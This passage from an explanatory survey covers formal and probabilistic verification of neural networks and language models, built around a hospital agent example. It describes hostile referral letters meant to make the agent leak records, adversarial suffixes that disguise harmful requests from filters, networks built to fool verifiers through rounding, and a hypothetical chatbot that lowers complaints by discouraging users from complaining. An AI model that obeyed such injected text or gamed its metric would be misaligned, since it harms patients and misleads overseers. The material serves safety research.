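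Rezazadeh and Davoodi found a fast way to calculate the exact minimum. Raising one token's score always pulls the average towards that token's value, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. There are 2ᴷ such combinations, but at the minimum, tokens with low values have their highest scores and tokens with high values have their lowest. Once the program has sorted the tokens by value, it only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones, which leaves *K* + 1 candidates. In the example, the four candidates give averages of 3, 2.25, 2.4 and 3, so the minimum is 2.25. With this bound, a verifier could prove that the average stays above 2, which it couldn't do with a bound of 1.8.

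The method was tested on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 patches per image and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, it certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for ordinary CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1%. On a fuller network, with an attention layer followed by ordinary layers, it certified 14.0% of clothing images at a change of 0.02, up from 5.6%.

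Longer inputs may be a problem. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, the new method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens and none with 32 or more. An earlier softmax bound did no better at those lengths. Trained networks can be easier to certify. The method certified 92.5% of images for a zero-or-one classifier with 49 patches. But a referral letter to the hospital could run to hundreds of tokens.

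Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can get a tighter bound using only the separate range of each score. To do better, a verifier would have to track how the scores vary together or how they relate to the values.

### Which resource runs out

Verifiers can run out of time before they decide a claim. While preparing the 2026 benchmark, Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 claims about the six image classifiers, and 2,994 (about 5%) were left undecided. For one of the wider networks, 14.33% were undecided.

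The other limit is memory, because standard implementations of bound propagation need the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on a single graphics chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread this memory load over two chips.

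Their first technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one very wide layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per chip. But to limit communication between chips, it falls back on interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds, and the resulting errors grow with depth. The final bounds were almost unchanged for the shallowest test networks, but were off by up to 792 for a network with six hidden layers. Such bounds are still correct but unlikely to prove anything useful.

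The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights. Each chip stores half of them and collects the other half one layer at a time, discarding each full layer after use. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks when the verifier only propagated bounds.

This saving disappeared once the verifier used branch-and-bound. α,β-CROWN stores a separate set of adjustable slopes for the lower lines of the undecided ReLUs in each subproblem. For a network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, handling 4,096 subproblems at once took about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it for slopes. Splitting the weights over two chips raised the peak on each by about 4 megabytes because of the extra communication. A larger image network had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, and splitting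 its weights also raised peak memory slightly.

Storing a large network is therefore the easier part of the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes. They tested only two chips and aimed to save memory rather than time. A verifier could also save memory by handling fewer subproblems at once, but this would take longer.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

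The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The usual 64-bit format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits. Between 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. The order of operations then changes the answer:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

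(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both equal 1. Neural networks mostly use shorter formats, which round more coarsely, and a single neuron may add thousands of terms. A graphics chip divides such a sum among many small processors and combines the partial results. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the chip processes together.

These differences are normally tiny, but they affected the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. In the CIFAR-100 results without tolerance, a tool called NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 claims, so both tools must have received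 full credit for contradictory answers on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and NNV dropped from first place on that benchmark to last.

A benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers had the same problem. α,β-CROWN received credit for refuting all 50 of the benchmark's claims, even though NeuralSAT received credit for proving 12 of them and CORA for proving 18. The rounding made it impossible to penalise either side under the stricter rule.

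For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and ran every counterexample on an ordinary processor. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the claim's conditions exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a tool that reported a proof. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid on other machines.

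An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where they hold for the output the deployed machine computes. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier tested, so none was practically sound.

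These networks were built to deceive, so the finding does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network. It matters most when a network's supplier might be dishonest, because the supplier could hide a behaviour that appears only on the customer's machine and still obtain a certificate from a respected verifier.

### Closing the gap

A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but by 2026 they had limited this claim to ordinary processors. PyRAT relies on graphics chips for larger networks, so the claim does not cover them. Most work in the field lacks this safeguard. Rezazadeh and Davoodi, for example, prove their theorems for real numbers but ran their main experiments in standard floating-point arithmetic.

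A verifier that rounds carefully is sound in theory, but its proof may still not hold on the deployed machine. For example, a verifier that evaluates (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gets exactly 1, with no rounding. A machine that adds the 1 first loses it to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

Fixing the order of operations solves this problem. If the deployed machine performs the same operations in the same order and precision as the verifier assumed, the bounds from interval arithmetic with careful rounding will contain its output, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. But these bounds are loose. CROWN gets tighter bounds by cancelling terms, which is exact only for real numbers, so a tighter method has to add an allowance for the rounding error it ignores.

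Alternatively, the verifier can allow for every possible order of addition. The rounding error from adding *n* numbers is at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is 2⁻²⁴ in the common 32-bit format. For 4,096 numbers, this is about 0.024% of that sum. The allowance applies to every neuron and grows through the layers, which makes close cases harder to prove. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

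A fixed order can also slow the network down, since graphics chips are fast partly because their software can rearrange sums to suit the hardware. The hospital's cloud provider would have to limit this rearranging, and a new chip or library that changed the order would require a new proof.

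## What can be proved about a large language model?

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the claims about them undecided. The hospital's language model has billions of weights, and its size is one obstacle to proving claim C, that hostile text will not make the agent disclose records. Another is that claim C provides none of the three things a verifier for image classifiers needs: a continuous set of inputs, a single output for each input and a formula for the acceptable outputs.

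The software usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the network computes. The same prompt can produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on another, so any claim to be proved has to be about the probability of an acceptable response. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁵ possible responses of 32 tokens. A verifier that propagates bounds would also have to propagate them through the whole network again for every token.

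An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 but can change text only by whole tokens. Replacing one word may reverse the meaning of a text, and the attacker can rewrite the whole text anyway. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. They conclude that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as a grammar.

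Nobody has a formula for "harmful" or "discloses a record". An agent could reveal a diagnosis without using any word that appears in the patient's file. Researchers therefore use an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a given output satisfies the property. The oracle might be a word list, a code scanner or another neural network.

### The tree of possible responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, first posted December 2025 and since revised) verifies one prompt at a time, which avoids the problem of covering many inputs. For a given prompt and oracle, it calculates guaranteed limits on *P*, the probability that the model's response satisfies the oracle. It runs the network normally instead of bounding the values inside it. A larger network therefore makes each run slower but doesn't add approximation error, which it does in CROWN.

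BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. A response is complete when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

$$\mu(t_1 \dots t_n) = p(t_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(t_2 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1) \times \dots \times p(t_n \mid \text{prompt}, t_1 \dots t_{n-1}).$$

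At any moment, the total probability of 1 is divided between complete responses that the oracle has accepted (*S*), complete responses that it has rejected (*V*), and everything unresolved (*U*). The unresolved part could turn out to be entirely bad or entirely good, so

$$S \;\le\; P \;\le\; S + U = 1 - V.$$

At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved point with the highest probability. If the response there is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. Otherwise, BEAVER expands it by running the network once to get the probability of every possible next token.

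As a simplified example, suppose the hospital's agent must acknowledge a letter in a few words, and the oracle rejects any response containing the patient number 4417. The model starts its response with "Noted" with probability 0.75 and "4417" with probability 0.25.

| Step | Response so far | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | expand | 0 | 1.00 |
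| 2 | Noted | 0.75 | expand | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Noted (end) | 0.60 | accept | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4417 | 0.25 | expand | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4417 (end) | 0.25 | reject | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Noted: | 0.15 | expand | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | Noted: 4417 | 0.10 | expand | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Noted: 4417 (end) | 0.10 | reject | 0.60 | 0.65 |

After step 5, satisfying responses have a total probability of 0.60, violating responses have 0.25, and 0.15 is unresolved. The next three steps assign 0.10 of the unresolved probability to violations, which lowers the upper bound to 0.65. If the hospital requires an acceptable response with probability at least 0.70, BEAVER can now certify the prompt as risky without resolving the last 0.05. It would certify the prompt as safe if the lower bound reached 0.70, and the prompt remains undecided while the threshold lies between the two bounds.

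Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their order of expansion is the most efficient for reaching a given tolerance *ε*. Reaching it means resolving every full or partial response more probable than *ε*. A response is never more probable than its beginning, so if a partial response exceeds *ε*, all its beginnings do too. Any verifier that builds the tree from the root must expand every partial response above *ε*, and BEAVER expands no others.

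Two shortcuts make the method practical. After each run of the network, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens and counts the discarded probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid. The oracle can also reject a partial response immediately if no later text can undo its violation. In the example, this would avoid steps 4 and 7.

### How often it certifies a prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. One oracle checked for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Another applied the rules of an insecure-code detector, and a third scored toxic language with the Detoxify classifier. Responses were at most 16 tokens long for the email task and 32 for the others. The threshold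 was 0.9, so a prompt was risky if it produced a violation more than 10% of the time.

The table adds up the results for the five models, giving 1,500 verdicts per task. The last column compares BEAVER with a verifier that samples responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Risky verdicts, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | about equal |
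| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times |
| Toxic language | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times |

The 7.6-fold gain therefore comes from toxicity alone. Toxic continuations can take many forms, each of them improbable, and a sampler has to generate each one in full before adding it to its total. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky for one Qwen3 model with about 175,000 runs of the network, while the sampling verifier certified four with about 740,000. Leaked addresses are short, and a few of them account for most of the probability, so sampling finds them too, although it needed 13 times as many runs as BEAVER.

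BEAVER certified a prompt as safe in 43% of cases for email addresses and about 14% for each of the other tasks. The prompts were deliberately hostile, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Safety is also harder to certify than risk at this threshold, because the verifier must find acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.9 to certify a prompt as safe, but violations totalling just over 0.1 to certify it as risky. A model that reliably refuses may phrase its refusal in thousands of ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, in which case the prompt stays undecided.

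More computation increases the number of safe verdicts, but slowly. For the smallest model on the code task, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe verdicts from 24 to 93 out of 300 and the average number of network runs per prompt from about 220 to more than 6,100.

Sampling settings matter as much. The main tests used the model's raw probabilities, which leave some chance of producing very unlikely tokens. Many deployed systems use settings that favour likely tokens more strongly. With one such setting, the smallest model's safe verdicts on the code task rose from 53 to 189, and only nine prompts remained undecided. A certificate for one setting doesn't apply to another, so a provider would have to verify the setting it uses.

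### What the certificate leaves out

Even a safe verdict allows a violation in up to one response in ten, which no hospital would accept for patient records. The shortcuts limit how far the threshold can be raised, because they leave some of the probability unexplored. On the code task, they left an average of 2.4% unexplored, and BEAVER could not certify a prompt with that much unexplored as safe at a threshold of 0.99.

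The guarantee also depends on how the oracle, Detoxify, judges toxicity. Detoxify flags text that scores above a chosen cut-off. In an earlier set of tests, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for one model from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each count is correct for its own definition of toxicity. The guarantee does not cover responses that Detoxify misjudges, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that any benchmark relying on such a classifier has the same limitation.

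Rounding also affects BEAVER's results. Its bounds hold for the probabilities it receives, but the software that ran the models did not return exactly the same probabilities each time. When the team repeated a test of 300 prompts with identical settings, three to six verdicts changed.

The tree also grows rapidly with the length of the response, and an agent's reply may run to hundreds of tokens. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce even longer responses. For these models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. In two such models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning chains containing apparently secure draft code led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the dangerous line, so the result doesn't show that the models switched from secure to risky code.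 Still, someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

Above all, each certificate covers only one prompt. The hospital could ask its provider, which has access to the token probabilities, to certify the agent's reply to a particular letter, but adding even a comma to that letter would require another certificate.

### Very rare responses

A threshold of 0.9 suits common failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding rare ones. It searches the same kind of tree but tries to find only harmful responses, and the total probability of those it finds is a lower bound on the chance of harm. To guide the search, the method uses the network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. The difference between the average activations for example harmful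 responses and for harmless ones gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial responses that are probable and whose activations align with this direction.

The direction is a heuristic, but a bad one can't make the lower bound false. Each harmful response found adds its true probability to the bound, so a poor search that misses some only makes the bound lower.

Ordinary sampling often gives no lower bound on the probability of harm, because a sample with no harmful responses is consistent with a probability of zero. In one experiment on a model with 3 billion parameters, 1,000 sampled tokens put the probability between 0 and 5.2%, with 95% confidence. With the same number of tokens, Nazeri and colleagues proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million, so harm was possible. The upper bound was still about 100,000 times the lower bound.

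In three of the experiments, the oracle was a list of three forbidden terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and compared it with BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt. BEAVER certified 92 as risky, and the search certified 51. However, the comparison used the 10% threshold, and the search is mainly meant to find violations far below 10%. Because the search gives only a lower bound on harm, it can never certify a prompt as safe.

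### From one prompt to a distribution

Statistical certificates cover many prompts by treating them as random draws from a stated distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues constructed between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts for each task by combining requests with hostile instructions, then drew the 300 test prompts from these at random. BEAVER certified 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B. A standard 95% confidence interval then implies that at least 90% of the prompts in that distribution are risky for the model.

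The method is less informative about safer models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the interval ran from 14% to 23%, but 23% is an upper bound only on the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. BEAVER left another 104 of the 300 prompts undecided, and some may be risky too, so the true share of risky prompts could be well above 23%.

Other researchers have produced statistical certificates for bias, multi-turn conversations and an agent's choice of tools. Some of this work uses randomised smoothing, making random changes to tokens instead of adding noise to pixels. In each case, someone has to choose the distribution. Such certificates work well for comparing models on a fixed set of known attacks, but an attacker who writes to the hospital doesn't pick a letter at random. If one letter in a million succeeds, the attacker only needs to find that letter and send it again.

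### Guarantees for a filter

A proof can also cover a filter placed in front of the model. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues did this with a procedure called erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024). Suppose that a filter recognises a certain request as harmful, and that an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, which the filter flags whatever the attacker added, so the system blocks the prompt.

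The proof for erase-and-check holds for a model of any size because it doesn't involve the model. Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore class the method as a certificate for a wrapper rather than for the transformer's own computation.

The number of versions of a prompt that the filter has to check depends on where the attacker can add text. If three extra tokens could be anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

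The more serious limitation for claim C is that the guarantee covers only requests the filter already recognises as harmful, so an attacker may evade it by rephrasing. A hostile referral letter might contain a polite request for another patient's file "for comparison". If the filter doesn't flag that sentence, erasing the words around it won't help.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

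Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states. Each token moves it between states, and each move carries a weight. Multiplying the weights along each path that the text allows, then adding the results, gives the automaton's value for that text. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

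The translation starts from the fact that attention is a weighted average, which a program can compute by reading one token at a time and keeping only two running totals. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 3 and 6, and their exponentiated scores are 1, 2 and 1. The total of exponentiated score times value goes from 0 to 6 to 12, and the total of the exponentiated scores goes from 1 to 3 to 4. Dividing 12 by 4 gives the attention output, 3. But the scores depend on which token is attending, so the program has to restart both totals for each new token.

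The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table's rank (the fewest rows whose weighted sums give all the others) is a finite number *r*, an automaton with *r* states reproduces the model exactly. Otherwise, a standard matrix technique finds an approximation with as many states as the user allows.

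The construction covers only one attention layer, whereas current language models stack dozens, with other layers in between. The table is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it needs more than 22 billion rows just to cover beginnings of up to two tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that uses samples of a model's output to decide, with a chosen confidence, whether its distribution is within a chosen tolerance of an automaton's. This would allow conclusions about a model whose weights are secret. But a property proved for the automaton would hold for the model only up to the tolerance, which could easily be larger than the probability of a rare disclosure.

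### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The methods for language models described so far do not use knowledge of how a trained network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that knowledge by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Such an algorithm could in principle make a proof much shorter.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower limits on their accuracy. The obvious proof runs the network on every list, which for four numbers between 0 and 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. But if the attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output, a proof can follow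 the same steps. It checks how much more weight the attention layer gives to one number than to another, then bounds how much the smaller numbers can disturb the result. This takes far fewer cases because the proof compares pairs of numbers rather than whole lists.

The team wrote 102 such proofs, which differed in how much of the mechanism they used. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore measure how good an explanation is.

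The main difficulty was "structureless errors". An explanation leaves out some of what the weights do, and this remainder looks like noise. Each piece of it may have little effect, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push the output in the wrong direction. Interval bound propagation has the same weakness.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that learn to combine permutations. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get useful guarantees from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests those explanations were incomplete.

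Both projects studied tiny networks with an exact definition of the right answer. Extending them to a large language model would require a nearly complete account of its mechanisms, and the largest efforts to produce one have changed priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now uses interpretability to investigate particular cases of misbehaviour and to monitor models' internal activity. Lindsey considers this work more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

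Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable. Even if this is right, a compact proof needs both a description of what each neuron responds to and a limit on everything that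 description leaves out, for every input the claim covers.

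## What would it take to prove that an AI system is safe in the world?

Claim D in the hospital example is that the agent will not cause serious harm. We cannot determine this from the agent's text alone, because the same sentence about a dose may be harmless to one patient and dangerous to another. The proofs described so far relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Claim D is about outcomes, so proving it also requires a mathematical description of how the outputs affect the world.

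Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general plan for such proofs. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
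- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the odds are known for some uncertain events, such as a component failing, but not for others. The proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. They place automated red-teaming at level 4 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

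*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the idea into a research programme for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its central safeguard is a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only if it has a valid proof. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would search for proofs. A simple, formally verified program would check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. The gatekeeper could check a whole system before release or each action before it takes effect.

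### A power-grid controller

Dalrymple considered power dispatch, the matching of electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, as one application. It seems to meet most of the plan's criteria for an early demonstration. Engineers broadly agree on how grids work and can measure them, and existing controllers provide a baseline.

As a simplified example, suppose a neural network controls the load on one transmission line, which can safely carry 100 megawatts. Every five minutes, the network raises or lowers the load. Between decisions, changes in demand can move the load by up to 5 megawatts in either direction. The world model treats any change within that range as possible, without assigning probabilities. A simple backup controller can take over at any time. It needs one five-minute step to start, then cuts the load by 10 megawatts per step.

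The specification is that the load never exceeds 100 megawatts. Suppose that the line carries 84 and the network proposes to add 8. In the worst case, the load after one step is 84 + 8 + 5 = 97, which is within the limit. But if the backup had to take over at that point, demand could add another 5 megawatts while it started, and the load would reach 102. The backup can protect the line only if it takes over at 95 or less. The gatekeeper therefore allows a change *u* to a load *x* only if

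*x* + *u* + 5 ≤ 95.

Adding 6 megawatts passes this test, but adding 8 fails, and the backup takes over while the load is still 84.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the network gateway. If the load is at most 95, an allowed action keeps it at most 95. If an action is refused, the backup takes over and can keep the load within 100 from there. The proof uses no facts about the neural network, so it holds for a network of any size. Dalrymple describes this kind of design as one way to build a gatekeeper.

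A real grid has many lines and generators that affect one another, so a single threshold isn't enough. The verifier needs a function that gives every state of the grid a number, chosen so that no permitted step leads from a low-numbered state to an unsafe one. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and proposes training neural networks to find such functions instead.

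The guarantee also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000 and five-minute steps, this lower bound is 97% for a day but only about 0.003% for a year. An error in the model may do no damage, so the line could be much safer than the proof can show.

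Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for short periods and renewing the proof. They also recommend a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model and switches to the backup if they disagree. In the example, a jump of 7 megawatts in one step would trigger the switch. However, the calculation showing that the backup can recover from 95 also assumed jumps of at most 5. The backup therefore needs its own, more cautious model, which would leave the network less room to act.

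### Defining harm

Unlike the load on a line, "harm" has no definition that an engineer can measure. Dalrymple gives an example of a broader specification, which is that the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To check this, the verifier compares what happens when the controller acts with what happens under the same circumstances when it does nothing, so blackouts that would have happened anyway don't count against the controller. It is less clear what "doing nothing" means for the hospital's agent once the staff rely on it.

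The specification still needs a definition of "harmed". In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the agent books a patient an appointment in six weeks when an earlier one was free. The booking did no harm if the default is the hospital's usual wait of eight weeks, but it did if the default is a guideline of two weeks. Someone has to choose the default, because it can't be derived mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

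They discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, may work until the chatbot starts to optimise for it. The chatbot could then reduce complaints by discouraging users from complaining.

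A specification for the whole system can be easier to write than one for the AI inside it. Engineers can define a collision between cars without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The hospital could require that a clinician approve every letter about medication before it goes out. A verifier could check that the system follows this rule without needing a definition of harm. But the rule doesn't imply claim D, since a tired clinician may approve a bad letter.

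### People in the world model

A world model for the hospital's agent has to cover the people who read its letters. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would be a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose to treat people as the grid example treats demand. The model lists a range of possible actions for each person, and the verifier proves that the specification holds for all of them.

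This works for the grid because the range is narrow. Human behaviour is harder to confine, since a nurse may misread any dose and a patient may ignore any warning. The gatekeeper will block almost every useful letter if the model includes such behaviour, but if the model omits it, the proof does not cover some of the most likely ways a patient could be harmed. A backup controller is also less useful here, because it can reduce the load on a line after a bad decision but cannot undo the effect of a letter a patient has already acted on.

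### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unlikely in the near term. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not cause a failure in the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software problems, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

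Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would screen DNA sequences and reject any that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Simulating a human body would also require detailed measurements of a real one as a starting point.

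This objection is strong against a proof that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, but much weaker against another of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain specified pathogens. That proof would have to cover only the machine and a list of prohibited sequences, without simulating a patient. It would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

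Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee appropriately. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This doesn't quite follow, because a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The attacker's model may also be stored in a network's weights, where no auditor can read it.

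Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least write them down where others can challenge them. Someone who tests the hospital's agent on 1,000 letters, for example, assumes that future letters will be similar. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and Dickson mainly objects to calling the result a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one approach among several but criticising papers that over-claim.

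Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems in time. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help to find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon produce complete models of physics or biology, or collect the data they need. Finally, Dickson asks how the owner of a machine can know that it is the one described in the proof. Ammann considers this an unsolved problem and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware could help.

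### What logic rules out

Other critics argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

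Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a patient's record. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* with its output switched off, then prints a record. The new program prints the record only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* concludes that no procedure can decide whether an AGI capable of running any program is aligned. But Rice's theorem, like Turing's, still allows proofs about particular programs. A gatekeeper has to be sound but not complete, so it can refuse every system that lacks a valid proof, even if some of those systems are safe.

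The theorem does not apply to finite systems. A language model with limits on the length of its prompts and responses has finitely many possible runs, so the obstacle to verifying it is computing time, as it is for network verification, which is NP-complete.

Engineers can also design systems with proof in mind, as Kang and Kim recommend. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem makes the alignment of an arbitrary model undecidable, but point out that developers can still build provably aligned systems by combining operations they have already proved aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture, and that the system should always finish within a finite number of steps.

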